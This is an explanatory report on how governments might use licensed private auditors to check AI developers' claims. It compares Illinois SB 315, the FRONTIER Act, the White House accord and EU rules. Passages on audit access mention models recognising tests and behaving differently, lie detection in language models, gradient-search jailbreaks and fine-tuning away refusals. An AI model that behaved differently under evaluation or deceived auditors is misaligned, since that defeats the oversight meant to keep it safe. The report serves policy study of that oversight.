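# Accredited private auditors as a government's means of checking AI developers' claims

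## What does it mean for a government to verify an AI developer through private auditors?

A government can license an outside private firm to check what an AI company tells it, instead of doing the checking itself. The company makes statements about its models, tests, computing use or safeguards, and the firm examines the company's records and systems and signs a conclusion. The government relies on that conclusion, much as a stock-market regulator relies on an accounting firm's opinion of a company's books. The arrangement matters most when the government wants to pass the company's statement on and needs it to be true, for instance when telling another state that the company has not trained something dangerous.

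This question has recently become a practical one in the United States. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Hiring an auditor is easier than producing a result that a government could vouch for, which also depends on several other people doing their jobs.

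### The chain of reliance

The developer first makes a *declaration*, a statement of fact to its government. An auditor examines the declaration and issues an *attestation*, a signed conclusion for others to rely on. A licensing body decides who may act as an auditor and supervises their work. The government then *vouches* for the declaration by assuring another government that it is true. The foreign government decides whether to believe these claims.

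Each party in this chain knows less than the one before it. The developer knows what it did, the auditor knows what the developer showed it, and the licensing body knows what is in the auditor's files. The foreign government may get only a one-sentence statement from a diplomat.

How much an auditor's signature should reassure a foreign government depends on how often the auditor would sign a false declaration. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the government is 70 per cent sure a declaration is true, and thinks the auditor would sign 95 per cent of true declarations and 40 per cent of false ones. A signature should then raise its confidence to about 85 per cent (0.7 × 0.95, divided by 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4). If it thought the auditor would sign only 5 per cent of false declarations, the signature should raise its confidence to about 98 per cent. If it thought the auditor would sign everything,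 its confidence should stay at 70 per cent. A real foreign government would have to guess how often the auditor refuses to sign false declarations, and it would have very little evidence to base that guess on.

An invented declaration will keep the rest concrete. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, tells its government three things:

1. **The training-run claim.** Since the start of the year the company has carried out no unreported training run above 10^26 operations. (A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and the number of arithmetic operations is a common measure of its size.)
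2. **The test claim.** The company's newest model scores below the danger threshold on a named test of how much it would help someone to make a biological weapon.
3. **The weights claim.** The company keeps that model's weights under a stated list of security controls. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the model.)

The three claims concern different kinds of fact. To verify the training-run claim, the auditor must establish that something did *not* happen, which means being sure the company has left nothing out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this the completeness problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The test claim is a measurement. The weights claim depends on what people and machines do every day, including days when no auditor is present.

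### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation, licence

People use these words loosely, and a government that means to rely on the results needs to keep them apart.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as running the biological-weapons test and recording the score. An *audit* is an outside examination of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. An auditor examining the test claim may well rerun the test, but will also want to know whether the company supplied the same model it sells, whether it ran the test several times and reported the most reassuring score, and who chose the threshold. *Certification* is a formal statement that a company or product meets a published standard. An audit can result in a certificate or in a report of the auditor's reservations.

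*Accreditation* is a formal finding by an authorised body that an auditor is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues point out that accreditation bodies already check product-safety laboratories against recognised standards, and that regulators can make this compulsory. A *licence* is the government's permission to act as an auditor, which it can withdraw. An accredited firm still needs a licence to have that authority, and a firm could be licensed without having been formally found competent and impartial. Several US bills and laws use the term "independent verification organization" for a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or models.

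The access a developer grants also limits what an auditor can conclude. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main types. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect or analyze the model's weights and internal activity. *Outside-the-box access* covers sources of information beyond the model itself, such as training records, computing logs, internal test results, documents and staff.

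Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone can mislead, partly because a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Such testing has a more basic limit when checking the training-run claim, because an auditor could question the newest model for a year without learning that the company had trained a second one.

### The comparison with company accounts

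Private auditing of AI developers is usually compared to the audit of company accounts. A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm, paid by the company, examines the underlying records and internal controls and signs an opinion on the statements. Investors, lenders and regulators who will never see those records rely on that opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created under a 2002 law, sets auditing standards and inspects and disciplines audit firms. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's properties and risks, to financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures to internal controls. They also warn that financial auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", which the public tends to mistake for a guarantee against fraud, and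 that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

The comparison is useful, but it fails in three places that matter here.

AI has few settled measurement standards, whereas accountants have detailed rules to draw on even when they disagree about hard cases. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, outside testers worked under one-off confidential contracts, and common benchmarks suffered from leaked questions and doubts about whether they measured the right thing. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) reviewed the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and found that its requirements were mostly procedural. A business must adopt an AI policy, assess impacts and keep documents, all relative to objectives it sets for itself.

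Standards can set precise thresholds. Hadfield and Clark also describe a Chinese standard for generative AI services that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. An auditor could easily check this. Whether such scores measure how dangerous a model is remains a separate problem, and it is the main difficulty with the test claim.

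Financial accounts stay accurate about the year they describe, but AI models change within weeks. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that developers were already updating their models' weights almost weekly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. The claims in the invented declaration would age at different rates. The training-run claim ages fairly slowly because it covers a past period. The test claim is out of date as soon as the company changes the model, and the weights claim can become false overnight if somebody copies a file.

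An investor who relies on a bad audit opinion can often sue the auditor. A rival state reading an audit report has no similar remedy that it would trust, and it has every reason to suspect that the developer, the auditor and the government are on the same side. It may also want the report for another purpose, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The rival state therefore needs more detail than other readers, but the government is least willing to share it with that state. Brundage and colleagues define "treaty-grade verification" as assurance that would hold up even if the audited company took every opportunity to deceive, and they say that the top two of their four AI Assurance Levels are not yet feasible.

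### Why a government might delegate, and what it keeps

One common argument for using private firms is that governments lack the staff. Brundage and colleagues say that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as new kinds of model appear. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have, by their own account, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Ball, who favours private bodies, does not consider hiring a particular weakness of government, because those institutes have by most accounts recruited well. Still, examining whole companies all year round is a much larger job than testing a handful of models before release, and a staff shortage that a small institute can tolerate might make the larger effort fail.

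Ball's argument is more about speed and money. Government agencies adopt new technology late, and he expects competent oversight of AI to depend on AI tools. Legislatures also underfund work they claim to support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties backed the controls, yet as of spring 2025 the bureau lacked the funds to enforce them properly and was using old computer systems.

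Trade secrets are another reason to use private auditors. A developer that opens its records to one agency can't be sure which other agencies will end up reading them, and Ball thinks companies would more readily show sensitive material to a neutral private body. Brundage and colleagues add that spreading the work among private auditors makes politically motivated investigations less likely. These seem like good reasons, but keeping a company's secrets from officials also keeps the evidence from them, so the government ends up vouching for claims based on an auditor's description of evidence it hasn't seen.

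A government can have private auditors check a developer's declaration, but it must decide for itself whether to assure a rival state that the declaration is true. An auditor can conclude, with a certain level of confidence, that the declaration was accurate on a certain date, based on the evidence the auditor saw. Whether that is enough for the government to give its assurance depends on the consequences of being wrong, what its intelligence services know, and how far it trusts this particular auditor. If the assurance turns out to be false, the other state will blame the government that gave it.

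Brundage and colleagues also leave the state to set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent or misleading audits. This takes some in-house expertise, because overseers who do not understand what they oversee are liable to approve whatever they are given. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from aviation, where the US regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself.

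### Where the idea came from

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint from December 2019, introduced the licensed private regulator to the AI debate. It proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulation as a service. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, and private regulators, some for profit and some not, would compete to sell companies a way of achieving them. The government would oversee the regulators. The proposal differed from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, would decide which outcomes counted. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, a company that such a scheme would cover.

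Clark and Hadfield knew that the record of such arrangements was mixed. They saw Boeing and the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as warnings, but were more encouraged by the private certification of medical devices and the British system of approved regulators for lawyers.

Companies might shop around for the softest regulator. In the fuller 2026 version, Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because each would have to show the government that it achieved the required outcomes or risk losing its licence. (A regulator could hold licences from several countries at once.) This works where the government can count outcomes, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, but it cannot count the biological attacks that an audit prevented. For their own example, private firms that test whether frontier models help with biological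 weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose a panel of experts instead. The panel would judge whether a firm's methods warrant "high confidence" that the model is safe from misuse, and would revisit that judgment often. This seems sensible, but the government would then need the same kind of experts whose scarcity was a reason for delegating.

Ball took up the idea in 2025 and made it voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. Developers could opt in to certification by one of them, with an annual audit, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection. To guard against lenient private bodies, Ball proposes collective punishment, which he admits is a blunt instrument. If the commission revoked a body's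 licence, every company under that body would lose its protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

Under this scheme, a government could not vouch for a developer that chose not to take part. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with the near-weekly updates Ball describes, although he expects automated monitoring to cover some of the time between audits.

In both of these schemes the private body writes requirements as well as checking that developers meet them. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) focus on the checking. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Private organisations would do the audits, and a body modelled on the US accounting board would oversee them. Of the proposals,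 this is the closest to what a government needs in order to vouch for developers' claims. However, several of the co-authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already test models for developers and could expect more of that work under such a system.

Brundage and colleagues discuss relations between states in only a few paragraphs of an appendix. They reason that competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access to their AI companies, but that an independent auditor trusted by both could confirm that each side is keeping to the agreed rules. The auditor in the chain of reliance is not quite that independent, since one of the two governments has licensed it.

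## Which governments already require or propose outside audits of AI developers?

Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a briefing on the new law by the law firm DLA Piper. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. California and New York have very similar laws that don't require outside audits.

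A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and have the federal government license some of the auditors. It has two rows in the table because it would create two separate audits. The European Union has a code of practice that developers may sign, and the legal power to send in its own experts. The White House accord is a promise by six companies.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Licence needed | Measured against | Access | What the government sees |
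|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | The developer | No | The Act's rules and the developer's own safety framework | All materials reasonably necessary | A redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | The developer | No | The developer's own framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | A redacted report, with an unredacted copy for the Commerce Department |
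| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | Yes | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The same, all year round | The full report, at the same time as the developer |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | No | The developer's internal controls | Not specified | Not specified; the auditor reports to the board |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | No | The systemic risks of each model | Adequate access to the model | Evaluators' reports, subject to confidentiality |
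| EU AI Act, Article 92 (law) | The EU's AI Office | No, the Office appoints | The Act's rules, or systemic risk | The model, including source code | Whatever its experts find |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, such a company must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make or a model escaping its developer's control.

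The company must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied. It can choose the auditor without official approval. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company kept its own promises. The state requires the company to describe its danger thresholds but does not set any. In the invented declaration, the company claims that its newest model scores below the danger threshold on a biological-weapons test. A company that set this threshold far too high could still pass the audit by running the test, comparing the score with the threshold and writing everything down.

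The audit could go further in one respect, because the auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the Act, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the Act requires the auditor to check whether the company's statements about risk are true, which is close to auditing a declaration. Auditors will probably read the duty more narrowly, because nobody can check every statement a large company makes in a year, and the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

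DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, and the Act's text supports this reading. The company redacts whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, then publishes the redacted report and sends a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the redactions stay in. Another clause exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the officials from freedom-of-information requests. The legislators evidently thought the officials might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit, but did not require companies to hand it over.

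Redaction would most weaken the company's claim about the security of its model weights. The company would, with good reason, black out any description of how it guards them, leaving the officials little evidence beyond the auditor's general conclusion. Illinois does not conduct foreign policy, so the government that might want to vouch for the company is the federal one, and the Act guarantees it only the redacted report on the company's website.

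Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs). Virginia has passed a law that only directs officials to study whether an IVO system would work and what effects it would have (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would set up a federal system under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their broader Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI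 Goes Federal* describes that earlier draft, which also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy.

Any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or has started to, would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Under Secretary about serious incidents. Audits would apply only to two tiers of bigger companies, with size measured over the previous three years:

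- **Large frontier developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. They would publish a safety framework and commission a compliance audit every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. They would do the same, and would also retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment.

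Anthropic probably belongs in the upper tier. A leaked filing showed revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. So the company spent about $12.6 billion, although some of that went to serving customers rather than to development.

A company enters a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. An independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but sold nothing would therefore face neither this audit nor the Illinois one. The revenue tests make sense for sparing small businesses, but they leave a serious gap if a government wants to use the audits to vouch for its developers to a rival state, which may worry most about a secretive laboratory with no products.

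The two audits check different things. Suppose a company promises in its framework that two employees must approve every copy of its model weights. The compliance auditor would check the logs to see whether two people approved each copy. The IVO would assess whether two approvals are enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. The compliance auditor needs no licence and works under much the same terms as in Illinois. One improvement is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not simply promise very little.

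Officials would also see more of the compliance audit than Illinois officials would, although the drafting is untidy. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access only to the redacted report. A later clause requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Of the two officials, only the Under Secretary would therefore receive the whole report, which may not be what the drafters intended.

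An IVO would have to judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether a model's benefits justify its risk is a political question, and an auditor has no special competence to answer it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Many people would not accept a 1 per cent annual chance of such a disaster, and a foreign country that shared the danger but few of the benefits would have even less reason to accept it.

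### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary that names its tests and methods, its procedure for making a company fix problems, the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the IVO only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

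The licence applies to the firm and its plan together. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if the plan was materially misleading, or if the firm departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence or failed in its duties under the Act. A firm could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is an unusual and sensible ground given how quickly tests of AI models go out of date.

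A firm would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to apply it. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, including every conceivable one. A report with 200 recommendations would help protect the firm's licence but would not help an official who needs to know which few matter.

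### The reporting cycle

An IVO would report as often as it judged necessary, and at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad report while it negotiated over the wording. (The bill doesn't forbid the firm from showing the company a draft first, though the Under Secretary's rules might.) A senior person at the firm must sign to certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. After that, the deadlines are short:

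- **Within 14 days**, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about each recommendation.
- **Within 7 more days**, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- **Within 30 days of receiving the report**, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

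The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material. This is a big improvement on Illinois, because officials could check the auditor's reasoning against the evidence instead of trusting its conclusion.

A report could go out of date before the next one is due, so the bill requires a supplemental report within seven days if the IVO determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer then has a week to respond, and the IVO has another week to judge the response. Everything must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the report. The seven days start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO that noticed a change in the model two months late could still meet the deadline.

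The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding or to check that a company had fixed a problem. This might be the bill's most useful power for a government about to vouch for a developer. The government could order a new assessment a few weeks before a diplomatic meeting instead of relying on an old report.

If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The order could cover a model that the company was still developing or using only internally, which matters because a dangerous model might do harm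 before anyone outside the company had heard of it.

A developer that refused to hire an IVO or denied it access could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first failure to hire an auditor is $1 million in total, or about two hours of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Neither federal audit is designed to check a developer's claim about its training runs. The bill would make large developers register, but the registration form covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not its training runs. An auditor might come across an undeclared run while checking that the framework covered every frontier model. A foreign government would want to know whether the list of runs is complete, but no provision requires the auditor to certify that it is.

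### Whether the bill will pass

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, listed no further step as of September. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by the end of that month Congress was at an impasse over AI and President Trump still opposed federal legislation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

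Even if Congress passed the same text quickly, on 1 March 2027, the first report from an IVO might not arrive until February 2029. The Under Secretary would have 180 days, until late August 2027, to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its licence that same week, the largest developers would have until August 2028 to hire one, and its first report might take another six months.

The Illinois audits may never happen if the federal bill passes, because it would stop states from imposing their own rules on third-party audits of catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws the provision targets. Illinois legislators partly anticipated a federal system, and their Act lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, including on audits.

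### The White House accord and the companies' proposals

The White House accord will probably put auditors to work sooner than any of these laws. According to Mascellino, it describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are effective. A committee of independent board members hears from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

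Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, notes in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" when they promise to meet regularly and discuss standards. By law, the binding agreements that Martin negotiated with companies for the committee had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord fails all four tests because a company could ignore it without breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers this path towards self-regulation a positive step in many ways.

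The December meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force made the accord somewhat firmer. Stan reports that, besides hiring an auditor by 31 December 2026, each company has now committed to forming an internal team and announcing a timetable for its technical controls by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committee is weaker, because the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

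The order of these dates is awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check. As Stan points out, nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The accord also lets each company decide what its auditor may see, and it sends the auditor's report to the board rather than to the government. Officials might get a copy by asking, since the companies want to stay on good terms with the White House, but officials could not tell another state that they were entitled to one.

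Still, the accord has the advantage of speed over the laws. If the companies keep their word, auditors will be working inside six of them a full year before the first Illinois audit, and legislators will be able to see what the work involves before they write detailed rules for it.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had designed and had been circulating in Congress. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government would also have to persuade a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. Without licensing, a government would have no simple way to exclude incompetent or compliant auditors and would have to judge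 each report by its signer's reputation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Resident evaluators would be better than an annual visit for checking the training-run claim, since they might notice a large computing job while it was running. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic does have an obvious interest in rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. That is a fair reason to examine the details, but it does not show that resident evaluators are a bad idea.

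### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the Union. The Act itself does not require an outside audit. Developers usually meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025 at the European Commission's invitation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

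A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for evaluators and found none suitable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. A company that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few qualified evaluators exist, companies could use this second exception often.

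These evaluations cover models and give the authorities little information about the rest of the company. They would help check the test claim. For the training-run claim, the Act has a separate rule that American law lacks. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission still depends on the developer to send the notice, and the rule helps little with a model that the developer never intends to offer in Europe.

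Article 92 of the Act backs up the Code by allowing the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, to evaluate a model itself when the company's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026, and a company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

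This is the only scheme in the table in which the government chooses the examiner, so the developer cannot pick a lenient firm. The experts report to the Office. Article 92 lets the Office investigate when it has a reason to, but it does not set up regular examinations. A government that wanted to vouch for a developer every year would need to use this power every year or combine it with regular audits by somebody else.

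### Models below the threshold

The American schemes define a frontier model too narrowly. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms.

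Anthropic would presumably still count as a frontier developer, since "most" allows for some larger models and one is enough. But the duties in both texts apply to frontier models, so the company's framework would not have to cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable, and the auditor would not have to examine it. A company whose models all stayed below the compute threshold would not be covered at all.

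The same problem undermines the training-run claim. A developer could truthfully declare that it had carried out no unreported run above 10^26 operations while secretly training the most capable model in the world. An honest and competent auditor would sign the statement, the government would vouch for it, and the foreign government would be reassured without learning of the secret model.

Counting the operations is also difficult. Both texts include the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They leave it unclear whether to count the computing a company uses to generate training data with another model, or to train a large model whose answers it uses to teach a smaller one. Two careful auditors could reach different totals for the same model and disagree about whether it exceeds the threshold.

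The FRONTIER Act would make the gap hard to close. It would require the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware, but would then allow the Under Secretary only to raise it. Better algorithms call for a lower threshold, because they reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 7 × 10^25 in 2027. The law would no longer cover that model, though it would be just as dangerous, and only Congress could lower the threshold. In Illinois, too, only the legislature can change the threshold, although from 2029 the state's emergency management agency may recommend changes in its annual report.

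The EU's rules are better designed on this point. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can raise or lower that threshold as technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Congress could copy this approach, or drop the computing test for the largest companies and rely on the spending test already in the bill. A company that has spent $10 billion on developing AI is worth auditing even if its best model was cheap to train.

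## What access does an auditor need to check each kind of claim?

The Illinois law entitles an auditor to whatever materials are reasonably necessary, but leaves the auditor and the company to settle which materials those are. The answer depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can learn a good deal about a model's knowledge of biology by questioning it, but can't find out that way who else has a copy of its weights.

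### Testing a model from outside and inside

Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in 2024. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly sent in questions and read the answers. This black-box testing can prove that a model has a flaw, but not that it has none. If a model refuses all 5,000 of an auditor's questions about growing a dangerous virus, the auditor still doesn't know how it would respond to a different phrasing.

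White-box access lets an auditor search for wording that makes a model misbehave instead of guessing at it. A program can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the output, then use the results to choose the next change. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

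The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has already learned dangerous information, and fine-tuning on a small number of examples can remove almost all of the refusals. If the model then gives instructions for growing the virus, it already contained that information before the auditor fine-tuned it.

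Examining a model's internal activity is a less mature technique, but it can provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model panders to its users. If no analysis of the internal activity can detect whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide what to examine. For example, an auditor who can read the company's own test results can spend the available weeks on areas the company neglected.

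Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, viewed black-box testing more favourably. They treated it as the minimum for an informative audit and left open when an auditor needs more. They also thought it had advantages. It works on any kind of model, carries less risk for the developer, and measures how the system would behave in use. The last advantage is now weaker, because models have begun to recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

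*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond access to the model and treats information and time as separate things that a developer can grant or withhold. It reports that outside evaluators typically get days, not weeks. It proposes three access levels, matched to the vague standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in ability might call for *grey-box access*, which adds some internal data such as the probability the model gave to each word. The paper reserves white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for step changes in what models can do, or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

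In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. Access to the model's internals hardly helped when the task was to estimate how differently the model treats two groups of people. The outputs already contained the necessary information, and the auditor mainly needed more of them.

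Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In one experiment, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors who could see all the model's internal layers scored about 0.7 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were tiny, with five numbers as input, so the exact scores mean little for a frontier model. But a false declaration is a form of cheating, so a government worried about false declarations has reason to give auditors access to more than the model's final answers.

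White-box access also helped auditors detect lies by language models. Auditors who had 3,000 transcripts but only the text and word probabilities scored 0.90, while those with just 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92. Deeper layers added almost nothing. However, the best-equipped auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds, so an auditor cannot rely on a lie detector to catch kinds of lies it was not trained on.

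### The test claim

In the invented declaration, the company says its newest model scores below the danger threshold on a biological-weapons test. An auditor can rerun the test with black-box access, but needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, with any separate filters switched off. The public version refuses many questions about pathogens, and filters may block others, so it could score low even if the model has dangerous knowledge. The auditor also needs to be allowed enough queries to rule out luck.

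A company that chooses which result to report can pass a test by luck. Suppose a model passes if it scores below 48, and its scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 3 from run to run. About one run in four will pass. A company that runs the test five times has a 77 per cent chance of getting at least one passing score, which it can then report truthfully. An auditor could expose this by rerunning the test many times or by checking the company's test logs, which are outside-the-box material.

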